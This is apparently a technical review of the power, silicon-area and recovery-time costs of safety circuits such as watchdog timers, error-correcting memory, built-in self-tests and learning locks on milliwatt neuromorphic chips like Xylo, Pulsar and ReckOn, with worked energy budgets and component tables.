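# Power and area costs of safety circuits on milliwatt neuromorphic chips

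## Milliwatt neuromorphic chips and how safety overhead is counted

A neuromorphic chip is an integrated circuit that runs a network of artificial neurons in hardware and keeps each neuron's memory close to the logic that updates it. The smallest ones continuously process the signal from a microphone, a radar or a set of electrodes, and wake a larger processor only when they detect something of interest. They draw a few milliwatts or less, sometimes only a few tens of microwatts (thousandths of a milliwatt). This low power is the main reason to choose them for wearables, battery-powered sensors and small robots.

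Some of these devices do work where failure matters, such as detecting epileptic seizures. Engineers usually protect electronics by adding circuits, such as a timer that resets a hung processor, spare bits used to correct memory errors, or a second processor core that checks the first. Each addition takes energy, silicon and time. Ten extra microwatts are negligible on a processor that draws several watts, but they take up nearly 30% of a 34-microwatt budget. Overheads of this size determine whether a neuromorphic chip keeps its advantage over an ordinary microcontroller once it has safety circuits. Published figures for chips this small are scarce, so readers can conclude little from one unless they know its year, its chip, and whether it was measured, simulated or estimated from a design.

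### Spikes, neurons and weights

In a spiking neural network (SNN), units exchange brief pulses, called spikes, and compute mainly when spikes arrive. In an ordinary neural network, units pass numbers to one another, and the hardware multiplies and adds at every step even when the input has not changed. The most common SNN unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running value called the membrane potential. Each incoming spike raises or lowers the potential, which leaks back towards its resting value between spikes. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the potential drops. Every connection has a weight, a stored number that sets how much a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's potential.

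On a digital chip all of this is integer arithmetic. Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HyVox*, built a speaker-identification system around Xylo Audio 3, a chip from the Swiss company SynSense, and derived the chip's update rule from its simulator. For a single neuron with a non-negative potential, and leaving out the 16-bit limits on the stored values, it amounts to:

$$J_t = I_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad I_t = J_t - \lfloor J_t/2^{a} \rfloor$$

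$$U_t = V_{t-1} - \lfloor V_{t-1}/2^{b} \rfloor + I_t$$

$$S_t = \min(\lfloor U_t/\theta \rfloor,\ 31), \qquad V_t = U_t - S_t\,\theta$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of spikes arriving on connection $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that connection. The synaptic current $I$ is a smoothed record of recent input, $V$ is the membrane potential, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $S_t$ is the number of spikes the neuron sends out in this time step. The integers $a$ and $b$ set how fast $I$ and $V$ leak. Dividing by a power of two only shifts bits to the right, which takes very little power or area. $I$ and $V$ are the neuron state, the values a neuron carries from one step to the next, and Xylo stores them as 16-bit numbers.

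*From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025), a tutorial on digital designs, describes processors that save energy by acting only when an event occurs and idling otherwise, so their consumption rises with the number of events. According to the tutorial, usually only 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. Because many neurons on a chip share the same wires, a spike between cores travels as a small data packet carrying its source address. Keeping the weights beside the logic also saves energy, since moving data takes most of the power on most computing platforms.

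Some chips build the neuron from analog parts instead, using a capacitor's charge to represent the membrane potential. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), analog circuits can reduce the power per operation when low precision is enough. However, they are subject to mismatch, where devices with the same design behave differently, and to drift over time.

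Most neuromorphic chips do not learn; they run networks whose weights were trained on a conventional computer. The survey *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found this to be the normal arrangement, and Katti and colleagues still describe it that way in 2026. On-chip learning, in which the device keeps changing its own weights in use, appeals to designers because sensors and surroundings change after the sale. The best small example is ReckOn, a 28 nm research chip from 2022 with a 0.45 mm² core and 138 kB of memory. It keeps eligibility traces, which are running records of recent activity that determine which weights to adjust and by how much. *ReckOn* (2022) reports that, at a supply of 0.5 volts, the chip uses 0.6 to 42 nanojoules per time step for inference (running the network without changing it) and 1.5 to 178 nanojoules for learning, or roughly two and a half to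 four times as much. Even so, the review *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) puts ReckOn's real-time learning at under 50 microwatts.

### Where the power goes

A chip's consumption has two parts, and safety circuits add to them in different ways. Idle power is what the chip draws when it has nothing to compute. It comes from current that leaks through transistors even when they are off, and from any clock that keeps running. Dynamic energy is the extra energy a computation uses. Each time a wire goes from 0 to 1, the supply uses about $CV^2$ of energy to charge it, where $C$ is the wire's capacitance and $V$ is the voltage. This is one reason designers of very small chips lower the voltage.

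SynSense measured idle and dynamic power separately on Xylo Audio 2, an earlier chip in the same family. *Micro-power spoken keyword spotting on Xylo Audio 2* (2024) reports 216 microwatts idle and 507 microwatts while the chip recognised spoken keywords, with the clock at 6.25 MHz. The difference of 291 microwatts is dynamic power, equivalent to 6.6 microjoules per inference. Idle power therefore made up about 43% of the total in continuous use.

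A chip's reported idle power depends on its clock speed and on what the measurement includes. Addy and colleagues measured 2.30 milliwatts for Xylo Audio 3 at 50 MHz, including the idle draw of the microcontroller beside it. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) reports that a Xylo processor falls below 100 microwatts when no input spikes arrive, less than a twentieth of the first figure. A safety circuit with a constant draw of 10 microwatts would add less than 0.5% to the first figure and over 10% to the second.

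The period over which idle power is counted matters just as much. The HyVox system takes in speech in three-second windows, and the chip uses 0.96 seconds and 1.63 millijoules of dynamic energy to process each one. Addy and colleagues report a total of 3.8 millijoules, which includes idle power for only those 0.96 seconds. That is right for a device that can cut the power between windows. If everything stays on for the full three seconds, idle energy alone is 6.9 millijoules and the total is about 8.5. Counting the full window more than doubles the baseline, so any fixed amount of safety energy becomes less than half as large a percentage of it.

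### Sizes and budgets of real devices

Xylo Audio 3 has room for at most 1,000 hidden neurons (those between input and output) and 31,744 one-byte recurrent weights (for connections among the hidden neurons). Addy and colleagues trained a network with 188,400 connections and had to prune it to 29,000. The deployed network used 832 hidden neurons and 27,259 recurrent weights, so a redundant second copy would not fit. Smaller tasks leave more room. In *Real-Time Sub-Milliwatt Epilepsy Detection Implemented on a Spiking Neural Network*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a seizure detector on Xylo with about 2,400 weights. They measured 287.9 microwatts for the core and another 87.4 microwatts for the interface that moves data on and off the chip. Several of the paper's authors work at SynSense.

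Pulsar, which the Dutch company Innatera put on the market in May 2025, is a more complex chip. According to IEEE Spectrum, it has twelve digital and four analog spiking cores, an accelerator for conventional convolutional networks, another for Fourier transforms, and a 32-bit RISC-V processor to manage them. Innatera's chief executive told the magazine that the chip can detect a person by radar on 600 microwatts and classify a sound scene on 400 microwatts. Innatera's product page, *Pulsar*, advertises "microwatt power levels", but XPU.pub's *Pulsar Adds Hardware to Innatera’s Neuromorphic AI Base* gives specifications that are more useful for a power budget: 0.5 milliwatts typical and 10 milliwatts maximum. All these figures come from the vendor, and the twentyfold gap between typical and maximum power presumably reflects how many of the cores and accelerators are running.

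The chip that uses the least power is POLYN Technology's analog voice detector, a single-function chip that draws about 34 microwatts in continuous operation. POLYN announced it in October 2025 as its first working silicon. CNX Software's *NASP NeuroVoice VAD chip enables always-on voice activity detection* (2025) lists 30 to 35 microwatts and an area of 1.2 mm². These figures also come from the company.

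| Device | Network | Silicon | Power | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylo, seizure detection (2024) | 1,000 hidden neurons | 28 nm, 6.5 mm², 124 KB memory | 287.9 µW core, 87.4 µW interface | Measured, Li and colleagues |
| Xylo Audio 2, keywords (2024) | – | – | 216 µW idle, 291 µW dynamic | Measured by the vendor |
| Xylo Audio 3 with host, speakers (2026) | 1,000 hidden neurons, 31,744 recurrent weights | – | 2.30 mW idle, 1.70 mW dynamic | Measured, Addy and colleagues |
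| Pulsar (2025) | 16,000 analog and 49,000 digital spiking parameters | 28 nm, 2.8 × 2.6 mm, 384 KB memory | 0.5 mW typical, 10 mW maximum | Vendor, via XPU.pub |
| POLYN voice detector (2025) | One fixed task | 1.2 mm² | About 34 µW | Vendor |
| ReckOn (2022) | 256 recurrent and 16 output neurons | 28 nm, 0.45 mm² core, 138 kB memory | Under 50 µW while learning | Research chip |

### What the safety circuits guard against

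A hung processor is the most ordinary of these failures. Pulsar's RISC-V core moves data in and out of the chip, and in HyVox a separate microcontroller accepts or rejects every speaker. If either processor stops, the spiking array can keep running, but nothing acts on its output. A watchdog timer handles this failure by resetting or disabling the system if the processor doesn't signal it in time. Xylo has no general-purpose processor on board, so its watchdog belongs on the host.

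A stray particle or a dip in the supply voltage can flip a stored bit, and the damage depends on where that bit is stored. *Heterogeneous SoC Integrating an Open-Source Recurrent SNN Accelerator for Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2026) lists the contents of ReckOn's memory as the weights and each neuron's threshold, leakage factor, membrane potential and eligibility traces. An error in a membrane potential tends to leak away, and HyVox clears the neuron state before every three-second window, but an error in a weight stays until something rewrites it. Weights on Xylo run from −128 to 127, and if the top bit of a weight of 3 flips, the weight becomes −125. Thresholds in the HyVox network lie between 1 and 142, so a single spike over that damaged connection could in most cases keep the receiving neuron silent for a while. Chips with many cores also store routing tables, which take about a quarter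 of all memory in NeuronFlow, a design Yousefzadeh cites. A flipped bit in a routing table sends spikes to the wrong place. Error-correcting codes, lockstep cores and triplication are the standard defences.

Neurons can also wear out or stick, so that they never fire or never stop. Analog arrays are more prone to this because of the drift and mismatch that Katti and colleagues describe. Innatera splits its analog engine into four segments because transistors that sit close together match better. A self-test that treats constant maximum firing as a hardware fault could reject a working chip, because healthy neurons can also fire this way when the network hasn't been retrained for the chip's arithmetic. When Addy and colleagues first loaded their network without retraining, neurons hit the ceiling of 31 spikes in 98.5% of the steps in which they were active, even though the silicon was sound.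 Retraining reduced the share to 3.7%.

An attacker who tampers with a chip can deliberately cause the same symptoms as a flipped bit, in as many places as they like. Attackers can often get in through features meant for developers. ReckOn has a serial port that gives access to its weight memory and configuration registers, and POLYN's chip has a debug port to its core registers, according to CNX Software. Pulsar has no memory that survives a loss of power, so a separate flash chip has to hold whatever the device loads at start-up, presumably including the weights. Anyone who can reach the board can try to rewrite that flash chip. Authentication tags, which are short values computed from the weights and a secret key, expose such changes.

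The last fault on the list is drift, which involves no broken part. On a chip that learns in use, an ageing sensor or a change in the wearer's habits can cause the network to drift unnoticed into untested behaviour, even if every weight update follows the learning rule exactly. Memory protection does not help, because each new weight is valid and correctly stored. Locks on learning can stop the drift. Monitors can detect it by checking the network's behaviour, and a fallback controller can then take over.

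### The energy sum

Suppose the device makes one decision every $t$ seconds. Without protection, each decision costs

$$E = P_{idle}\,t + E_{dyn}$$

where $P_{idle}$ is the idle power and $E_{dyn}$ the dynamic energy of one decision. With protection it costs

$$E' = (P_{idle} + P_s)\,t + (1+h)\,E_{dyn} + \sum_k e_k\,\frac{t}{T_k}$$

The constant added draw $P_s$ covers whatever runs all the time, such as a watchdog's counter and the leakage of the extra transistors. The fraction $h$ is the rise in dynamic energy, for circuits that do extra work whenever the network does; error-correcting memory is the plainest case, because every read has more bits to fetch and check. The last term covers jobs that come round on a timer. Check $k$ costs $e_k$ joules and runs every $T_k$ seconds, so it runs $t/T_k$ times per decision, which may be far less than once. Subtracting the first line from the second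 and dividing by $t$ gives the added power:

$$\frac{E'-E}{t} = P_s + \frac{h\,E_{dyn}}{t} + \sum_k \frac{e_k}{T_k}$$

Only the middle term depends on how often the device decides.

This example applies a hypothetical but modest set of protections to the measured figures for Xylo Audio 2: 10 microwatts of constant draw, 5% more dynamic energy, and a weight check that uses 5 microjoules every ten seconds. At 291 microwatts of dynamic power and 6.6 microjoules per inference, the chip in continuous use completes an inference about every 22.7 milliseconds. The right-hand column assumes a device that runs one inference a second and idles in between.

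| Energy per decision | Continuous, t = 22.7 ms | One a second, t = 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 11.5 µJ | 222.6 µJ |
| Constant draw | + 0.23 µJ | + 10.0 µJ |
| Extra dynamic energy | + 0.33 µJ | + 0.33 µJ |
| Periodic check | + 0.01 µJ | + 0.50 µJ |
| Overhead | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The two percentages match only because of the numbers chosen, and their components are quite different. In continuous use, the rise in dynamic energy is the largest component, at 58% of the overhead, so it would be worth looking for a memory code that uses less energy. At one decision a second, the constant draw accounts for 92% of the overhead, so improving the memory code would save almost nothing.

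$E_{dyn}$ covers all the computing between one decision and the next, because a network that must process sound continuously spends more dynamic energy per decision when decisions are further apart. If the chip sleeps for part of the time, $P_{idle}$ is the average over time asleep and awake, and $e_k$ includes the energy of waking the chip for any check that requires it. The sum excludes the energy of actual repairs, since reloading the weights once a month adds a negligible amount per decision.

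An overhead percentage also depends on whether the baseline is the core, the whole chip or the whole device. *Voice Key Word Spotting with Akida Pico*, a December 2026 post on Design & Reuse by the chip company BrainChip, describes a keyword-spotting core that runs a different type of recurrent network from the spiking ones above. BrainChip estimates, before any chip has been made, that the core will draw about 50 microwatts. The microphone that feeds it draws 216 microwatts. A 10-microwatt safety circuit would add 20% to the core's power but less than 4% to the combined power of the core and microphone, so a vendor and a critic would probably cite different figures.

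### Area and delay

Circuit areas in square millimetres are hard to compare across manufacturing processes, because the same circuit shrinks as transistors do. Designers therefore measure a circuit's size in gate equivalents (GE), which is its area divided by the area of a simple two-input NAND gate in the same process. *CMOS Implementation of Field Programmable Spiking Neural Network for Hardware Reservoir Computing* (Duran, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) describes a real 65 nm spiking chip in which one neuron takes up about 540 GE. A safety circuit of 5,400 GE would take up as much area as ten such neurons.

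The neuron that Duran and colleagues built is largely analog, with a capacitor and two oscillators, so its figure of 540 gate equivalents (GE) measures area rather than the number of gates. Area is also a poor guide to energy use, because a large block that rarely switches can draw less power than a small one with a running clock. Memory is better counted in bits, because memory cells pack far more tightly than logic, and memory takes up much of the silicon on chips like these.

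Assuming a round figure of 0.5 µm² per gate in a 28 nm process, a circuit of 10,000 gate equivalents covers 0.005 mm². That is 1.1% of ReckOn's core and less than 0.1% of the 6.5 mm² that Li and colleagues give for Xylo. Area is seldom an obstacle for circuits of this size, but it can be when duplicating a whole core or adding a large block of memory.

Delay here means the time from when a fault occurs until the device works properly again or reaches a safe state, such as outputs switched off. It consists of detection time and recovery time. If a check runs every $T_k$ seconds, a fault waits half an interval on average, and a full interval at worst, before the next check begins. Detection time also includes the time the check takes to run. Checking more often detects faults sooner but uses more power. The 5-microjoule check in the example above uses half a microwatt when it runs every ten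 seconds. Running it ten times a second would cut the worst wait to a tenth of a second but raise the power to 50 microwatts, more than POLYN's entire chip draws.

Recovery can take longer than the repair. Sending 31,744 one-byte weights over a serial link at one megabit per second takes about a quarter of a second. But a spiking network also has to rebuild its neuron state, and the software around it may need several results before it can make a decision. HyVox averages three windows of three seconds, so after a complete restart it needs nine seconds of speech before its first full decision.

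Published latencies require the same care because they may measure different intervals. POLYN announced 50 microseconds per inference for its voice detector, while the specifications from CNX Software list a delay of 25 milliseconds for detecting a voice, five hundred times as long. The first figure is the time for one pass through the network. The second is the delay a user would notice, and is the figure to use in a safety argument.

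### Fixed costs on a small budget

The overhead of some protections grows with the size of the network. Error-correcting bits scale with the memory, and checking all the weights takes longer when there are more of them, so both add little overhead to a small network. Other circuits need a minimum amount of power and area regardless of network size. A watchdog needs a counter and its own clock source whether the chip has a thousand neurons or a million, and a voltage sensor does not need less power or area because the rest of the chip uses little power.

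A safety circuit that draws constant power takes a larger share of the budget on a lower-power chip. A draw of 10 microwatts is 1% of a 1-milliwatt budget, 10% of a 100-microwatt budget, and 29% of the 34 microwatts that POLYN announced for its chip. If the POLYN chip were the only load on a battery, adding the circuit would shorten battery life by 23%. If the chip were paired with a microphone that streams at 216 microwatts, like the one in BrainChip's post, the circuit would add only 4% to their combined power.

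The safety circuit's relative overhead becomes significant again when the device sleeps. In BrainChip's reference design, the microphone draws 36 microwatts in a low-power mode until it detects a sound, and the recognition core sleeps meanwhile. If the safety circuit has to stay on during silence, which for many of these devices lasts most of the day, its 10 microwatts add about 28% to the microphone's draw.

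## Watchdog timers, safe states and locks on learning

A watchdog timer can draw far less than the 10 microwatts assumed in the examples above. Texas Instruments' *TPL5010 Nano-Power System Timer With Watchdog Function* (2015) describes a separate watchdog chip that draws 35 nanoamps, which at 2.5 volts is less than a tenth of a microwatt. Most of the energy usually goes into sending the signal that prevents a reset, because a sleeping processor has to wake up to send it.

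### Inside a watchdog

A hardware watchdog needs an oscillator, a counter and a stored timeout. *FATAL+* (2012) describes a version in which the oscillator increments the counter, a register holds the timeout, and a latch records when it expires. The processor restarts the count with a refresh signal, either a pulse on a wire or a write to a register. If the processor hangs, the refreshes stop, the count reaches the timeout and the watchdog pulls the processor's reset line.

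Some designs count down instead. Nordic Semiconductor's *WDT*, the manual page for the watchdog in its nRF54L microcontrollers, gives the timeout in seconds as

$$t = \frac{CRV + 1}{32768}$$

where $CRV$ is the number loaded into the counter at each refresh and 32,768 is the clock's ticks per second. A value of 983,039 gives 30 seconds. The watchdog in OpenTitan's *AON Timer Technical Specification*, an open-source chip design, has two thresholds, "bark" for a warning and "bite" for the reset.

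A watchdog that runs from the processor's own clock stops when that clock stops. For this reason, *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) calls for an independent clock and power supply. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, published by In Compliance, goes further and recommends a watchdog outside the processor's chip, where a defect in the processor can't disable it. That favours an external watchdog for a safety-critical wearable, even if its microcontroller already has one built in.

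### What each type misses

A simple watchdog accepts a refresh at any moment before the timeout. It catches a complete hang, but Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* describes a fault it misses, in which the processor is stuck in a loop that contains the refresh instruction and so keeps restarting the counter before the timeout.

A windowed watchdog also treats a refresh that comes too early as a fault, so it catches the runaway loop. Tiny Tapeout's *SPI-Configurable Watchdog Timer*, an open design, can reject refreshes in the first half, quarter or eighth of each interval. After a fault, the processor has 1.31 milliseconds to cancel the reset by clearing the fault flags. Refreshes sent during that time have no effect, so a runaway program can't prevent the reset by continuing to send them.

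An event-driven processor wakes at irregular times, so if it sends a refresh whenever it is awake, two sounds in quick succession could make it refresh too early and cause a reset. A short closed window prevents most of these resets. The windowed chip in Texas Instruments' *TPS3436-Q1 Automotive Nano IQ Precision Window Watchdog Timer* (2022) can reject refreshes for the first 100 milliseconds and accept them for the following 6.3 seconds, which still catches a tight loop that keeps sending refreshes. Software can avoid the remaining resets by recording when it last sent a refresh.

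Neither type can detect whether the program is computing correctly. A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number and requires a reply calculated from it. Texas Instruments (2024) builds one into a communication chip for vehicles. The reply is four bytes long, and each byte must arrive in order and at the right time. *In Compliance* assigns this type to systems with the strictest safety requirements, because a correct sequence of answers is evidence that the right code is running in the right order.

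Even so, the watchdog's questions test only the processor that answers them. In a device like HyVox, the speaker-identification system built around Xylo Audio 3, the host microcontroller could answer every question while the spiking array beside it had stopped or was running on corrupted weights. A more elaborate watchdog would also miss these faults unless the answer depended on something the array had done.

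### Current, timeouts and area

The window adds no measurable current. The TPS3436-Q1 typically draws 250 nanoamps, and Texas Instruments (2022) gives the same figure for the TPS3435, the version without a window. Temperature has a larger effect. The datasheet's maximum for the TPS3436-Q1 is 0.8 microamps up to 85 °C and 3 microamps up to 125 °C. Texas Instruments' *TPS3430 Window Watchdog Timer with Programmable Reset Delay* lists 10 microamps for an earlier windowed part, so a designer who reuses an old circuit may use forty times as much current as necessary.

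Watchdogs built into microcontrollers vary just as widely. Microchip's *eXtreme Low-Power (XLP) Features* lists 500 nanoamps for a windowed watchdog on a microcontroller that draws 50 nanoamps in sleep. Another Microchip datasheet specifies less than 400 nanoamps, with timeouts of up to 25 days. The STM32L475 microcontroller has shorter timeouts, from 125 microseconds to 32 seconds, according to course notes from the Swiss engineering school HEIA-FR. The watchdog on Nordic's older nRF52832 typically draws 0.3 microamps and at most 2, according to the specification Remo quotes in *Maximum run current of the watchdog* on Nordic's forum. For the newer nRF54L15, Nordic Semiconductor lists 2.2 microamps, or 2.8 if the device has no external crystal running.

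Turning on the watchdog raised the idle current of one developer's device by about half, from 4.3 microamps. In the forum thread *nRF54L10 with watchdog*, a Nordic engineer explained that the counter itself uses very little of the extra current. The newer chips switch off more of their circuitry during sleep, and an active watchdog keeps one of those sections on. On the nRF52 series that section was already powered, so the watchdog added almost nothing. A neuromorphic chip that saves power by shutting down whole sections could have the same problem.

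The table gives the manufacturers' typical currents, multiplied by 1.8 volts to make them comparable. Actual current changes somewhat with the supply voltage.

| Watchdog | Type | Current | Power at 1.8 V | Share of a 34 µW budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL5010, external | Simple, wakes the processor | 35 nA | 0.06 µW | 0.2% |
| TPS3436-Q1, external | Windowed | 250 nA | 0.45 µW | 1.3% |
| TPS3430, external | Windowed | 10 µA | 18 µW | 53% |
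| Microchip XLP, built in | Windowed | 500 nA | 0.9 µW | 2.6% |
| nRF52832, built in | Simple | 0.3 µA | 0.54 µW | 1.6% |
| nRF54L15 with crystal, built in | Simple | 2.2 µA | 4.0 µW | 12% |

Gate counts are harder to find than current figures, but an open design allows an estimate. The default watchdog in aesc-silicon's *Hardware Watchdog Timer (WDT)* has a 32-bit counter and a 16-bit prescaler, which slows the clock before it reaches the counter. Including the registers that hold their settings and a few control bits, the design uses about 102 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells). Assuming six gate equivalents (GE) per flip-flop and as much again for the surrounding logic, the circuit needs roughly 1,200 GE. A window adds about 36 flip-flops, which brings the total to around 1,700 GE.

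At the 0.5 µm² per gate assumed earlier for a 28 nm process, 1,200 gate equivalents cover 0.0006 mm², or 0.13% of the core of ReckOn, the small research chip that learns in use. In the 12 nm process of *CV32RT* (2023), at 0.121 µm² per gate equivalent, they would cover about a quarter as much. The estimate leaves out the independent oscillator, which could be larger than the counter. Even with a generous allowance for the oscillator, area is no reason to omit a watchdog.

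### The cost of a refresh

Suppose the host processor draws 13 milliwatts when awake and needs one millisecond to wake, send a refresh and go back to sleep. Each refresh then takes 13 microjoules, so refreshing once a second uses an average of 13 microwatts, about 150 times the power of the TPL5010. In the earlier energy sum, the refresh counts as a periodic job with $e_k$ = 13 µJ and $T_k$ = 1 s.

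Those 13 microwatts would add 6% to the 216 microwatts that Xylo Audio 2 draws when idle, and 38% to the 34 microwatts of POLYN's voice detector. Refreshing the watchdog every ten seconds cuts the average to 1.3 microwatts, but a hung processor then goes undetected for longer.

Nearly all of this energy goes into waking the processor. The TPL5010 requires a reply pulse of only 100 nanoseconds, so a refresh takes almost no extra energy if the processor is already awake to handle a result from the network. A device that hears speech every few seconds can therefore refresh its watchdog during wake-ups it already needs. In a silent bedroom, the same device has no results to handle, so the watchdog becomes the main reason its processor wakes.

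Question-and-answer watchdogs keep the processor awake longer. Sending a one-byte question and a four-byte answer over a one-megabit-per-second link takes 40 microseconds, excluding addresses and the calculation, and uses about half a microjoule at 13 milliwatts. This is small compared with the energy used to wake the processor. However, Texas Instruments divides each interval into two equal response windows, and a processor that has to reply in both may need to wake twice, which would double the 13 microwatts.

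Nordic Semiconductor's watchdog can pause while the processor sleeps, so it needs no refreshes during silence. Pausing also leaves the device unprotected if the processor fails to wake. On an early engineering sample, Nordic found that pausing the watchdog could raise the idle current from 3 to 400 microamps if the processor went to sleep within 125 microseconds of a refresh.

### Recovery time and safe states

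After a hang, the device is out of action for

$$D = t_{detect} + t_{reset} + t_{reload} + t_{state}$$

that is, the wait for the timeout, the length of the reset pulse, the time to reload the weights, and the time the network needs to rebuild its neuron state. Xylo Audio 3's 31,744 recurrent weights, at one byte each, take about 25 milliseconds over a 10 Mbit/s link.

A watchdog can take longer than its datasheet timeout to reset a hung processor. The TPL5010 sends a wake-up pulse at the start of each interval and requires a reply at least 20 milliseconds before the next pulse. If the processor replies promptly and then hangs, the timer treats that interval as healthy and resets the processor only at the end of the following one, almost two intervals after the fault. Intervals set below one second can also be off by up to 100 milliseconds either way.

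| Watchdog and setting | Longest wait | Reset pulse | Weight reload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPL5010, 1 s interval | 2.0 s | 320 ms | 25 ms | 2.35 s |
| TPS3436-Q1, 80 ms timeout | 80 ms | 10 ms | 25 ms | 115 ms |
| Tiny Tapeout, 83.9 ms timeout | 85 ms, with grace period | 10.5 ms | 25 ms | 121 ms |

These totals use nominal timings and leave out the time needed to start the host's software and rebuild neuron state. Reloading accounts for about 1% of the delay in the first row and over a fifth in the other two. On the slower 1 Mbit/s link, reloading would become the largest part of the delay in both faster designs, so shortening the timeout further would do little to reduce it.

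The delay has to be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval, which CentOS, a Linux project, defines as the time between a fault and a potentially hazardous event. A voice-controlled lamp can stop working for two seconds without hurting anyone. A small robot moving at one metre per second would travel more than two metres before the TPL5010 in the table got it working again, so its motors need a faster way to stop.

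Resetting as little as possible can shorten the delay. If only the host hangs and the spiking array keeps its power, the weights can stay where they are. In Compliance describes watchdogs with two outputs. One interrupts the processor after, say, 100 milliseconds, and the other cuts the processor's power or communications if it still hasn't recovered at 500 milliseconds.

A reset doesn't help if the fault is still there. A processor that loads a damaged program from flash will hang again, and the device can drain its battery by restarting repeatedly. In Compliance suggests that start-up software read the cause of the last reset and enter a safe mode after too many resets in a row. The TPS3436-Q1 can also latch its output, holding the reset until the fault clears. Tiny Tapeout's *CTW-SPMS*, an open power-supervisor design, forces every output off after a critical fault.

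The safe state depends on the device. A voice lock can reject everyone, and a robot can cut power to its motors. A seizure detector with its outputs off looks the same as one that has found no seizure, so its safe state has to include an alarm that works without the network. If a device must keep running, a simpler controller can take over after the reset.

### SpiNNaker and its successors

SpiNNaker, a computer for simulating up to a billion spiking neurons, is an early neuromorphic design with all of these mechanisms. *SpiNNaker* (Navaridas, Furber and colleagues, 2013) describes a 100 mm² chip with 18 ARM cores, each meant to simulate about 1,000 neurons. A full machine would contain 65,536 of these chips. SpiNNaker is far outside the milliwatt class, but its designers also had to limit the power and area used for protection.

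Each chip sets aside one core as a monitor processor that checks the other parts and disables faulty ones. At power-on, every core tests itself, and the healthy ones compete for a register that makes the winner the monitor. A watchdog then supervises the monitor. If the monitor stops responding, the watchdog first triggers a soft reset, which lets data transfers finish before the reset. If that fails, a hard reset restarts the chip and another core takes over as monitor. Neighbouring chips can also choose a new monitor, copy in fresh start-up code or, as a last resort, switch off the failed chip's clocks.

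Cores and their private memories cover 79% of the chip, so each of the 18 cores takes up about 4.4% of its area. The spare cores also make some chips with manufacturing defects usable. Of the first 46 chips that Navaridas and colleagues examined, 30 were flawless and another 12 had 17 working cores. Because any core can do any job, 42 of the 46 were usable.

The private memories have no error detection, although they fill half the chip. Navaridas and colleagues call this a pragmatic choice in favour of speed and capacity. The watchdog resets the core if a flipped bit crashes a program, but if the bit only makes some neurons fire wrongly, the design relies on the network to tolerate the error, as brains do. That is reasonable for a simulation with a billion neurons, but the argument is much weaker for Xylo, which has at most 1,000 hidden neurons and may be used to detect seizures.

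Later milliwatt chips have no spare processors, so they can't elect a monitor as SpiNNaker does. If Pulsar's single RISC-V core hangs, no other core can take over, and Xylo depends entirely on its host. An extra core that took up the same share of the chip as a SpiNNaker core would be small enough to add, but it would draw power whenever it was monitoring. An external watchdog needs much less power, but it can only restart the existing processor.

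### When silence is ambiguous

An event-driven chip such as the Xylo processor produces no output when it receives no input spikes, but also when its input stage has failed or its clock has stopped. A watchdog that took output spikes as its refresh signal would therefore reset a healthy device during any long quiet period. If the host refreshed the watchdog on a schedule instead, a dead array would go undetected for as long as the host kept running.

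SpiNNaker has a related problem in the links between its chips. The chips exchange data by handshake, so the sender waits for an acknowledgement before sending again. If noise destroys the acknowledgement, both sides can wait forever. The link itself can't time out, because its circuits have no clock and register only the order of events. Navaridas and colleagues simulated about a million packets under extreme noise, and a conventional interface locked up on 1.6% of the packets hit by a glitch. Their redesigned interface never locked up, but it read 83% of those packets correctly, compared with 92% for the conventional one. They accepted the loss because a network can do without a few spikes, while a locked link carries no data until it is reset.

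A chip can test the array as a whole by sending in a known pattern of spikes and checking that the expected output comes back. On the neuromorphic chip, Xylo Audio 2, each test would use about as much energy as one inference, which is 6.6 microjoules. One test a second would therefore add 6.6 microwatts of dynamic power, or 3% of the chip's idle draw, and one every ten seconds would add 0.66 microwatts. HyVox needs 1.63 millijoules to process a full three-second window of speech, so running a test of that length every ten seconds would take 163 microwatts. Its tests would have to be shorter or much less frequent. One full-window test an hour would average less than half a microwatt.

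The host can use more energy than the inference. If the 13-milliwatt processor wakes for a millisecond to start the test and another to check the result, it uses 26 microjoules, four times what Xylo Audio 2 uses. If it stays awake for the whole 22.7 milliseconds of the inference, it uses 295 microjoules. It is best to combine the test with the refresh, so that the host refreshes the watchdog only after the array has given the right answer. The same wake-ups then serve both purposes, and a dead array triggers a reset just as a hung processor does.

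A single test pattern excites only some of the neurons, so a correct response is good evidence that the clock, input and output work, but weak evidence about any particular weight. Spikes injected after the microphone do not test the microphone. The test also disturbs the neuron state. This does no harm in HyVox if the test runs between windows, because HyVox clears its state before each one. A continuous detector, however, misses whatever happens during the test and for a short time afterwards. On an analog array, the response varies with temperature and age, so the check has to accept a range of answers.

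On chips that learn, the network may also learn from the test spikes. It could gradually come to recognise a test pattern repeated every ten seconds, so learning has to stop during the test.

### Freezing the weights

A hardware lock stops learning by blocking writes to the weight memory, which stores a new value only when its write-enable wire is active. The lock consists of a flip-flop, which stores one bit, and a gate on that wire. While the bit is set, the gate blocks write requests from the learning circuit. Inference continues because it only reads the weights. The flip-flop and gate take up about ten GE, less than 2% of the area of the single 65 nm neuron that Duran and colleagues built. A chip that stores weights and neuron state in the same memory needs a somewhat larger lock, which must check each address so that neuron state can still be written.

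Watchdogs already use this kind of circuit to protect their own settings. In the aesc-silicon design, a write-once bit prevents software from disabling the watchdog or changing its timeout. Tiny Tapeout's design has a similar bit that stays set until a hardware reset. A bit that controls learning should start locked, because otherwise every reset would unlock the weights when the device is least trustworthy. A designer could also combine the watchdog and the lock, so that permission to learn expires after a few minutes unless the host renews it.

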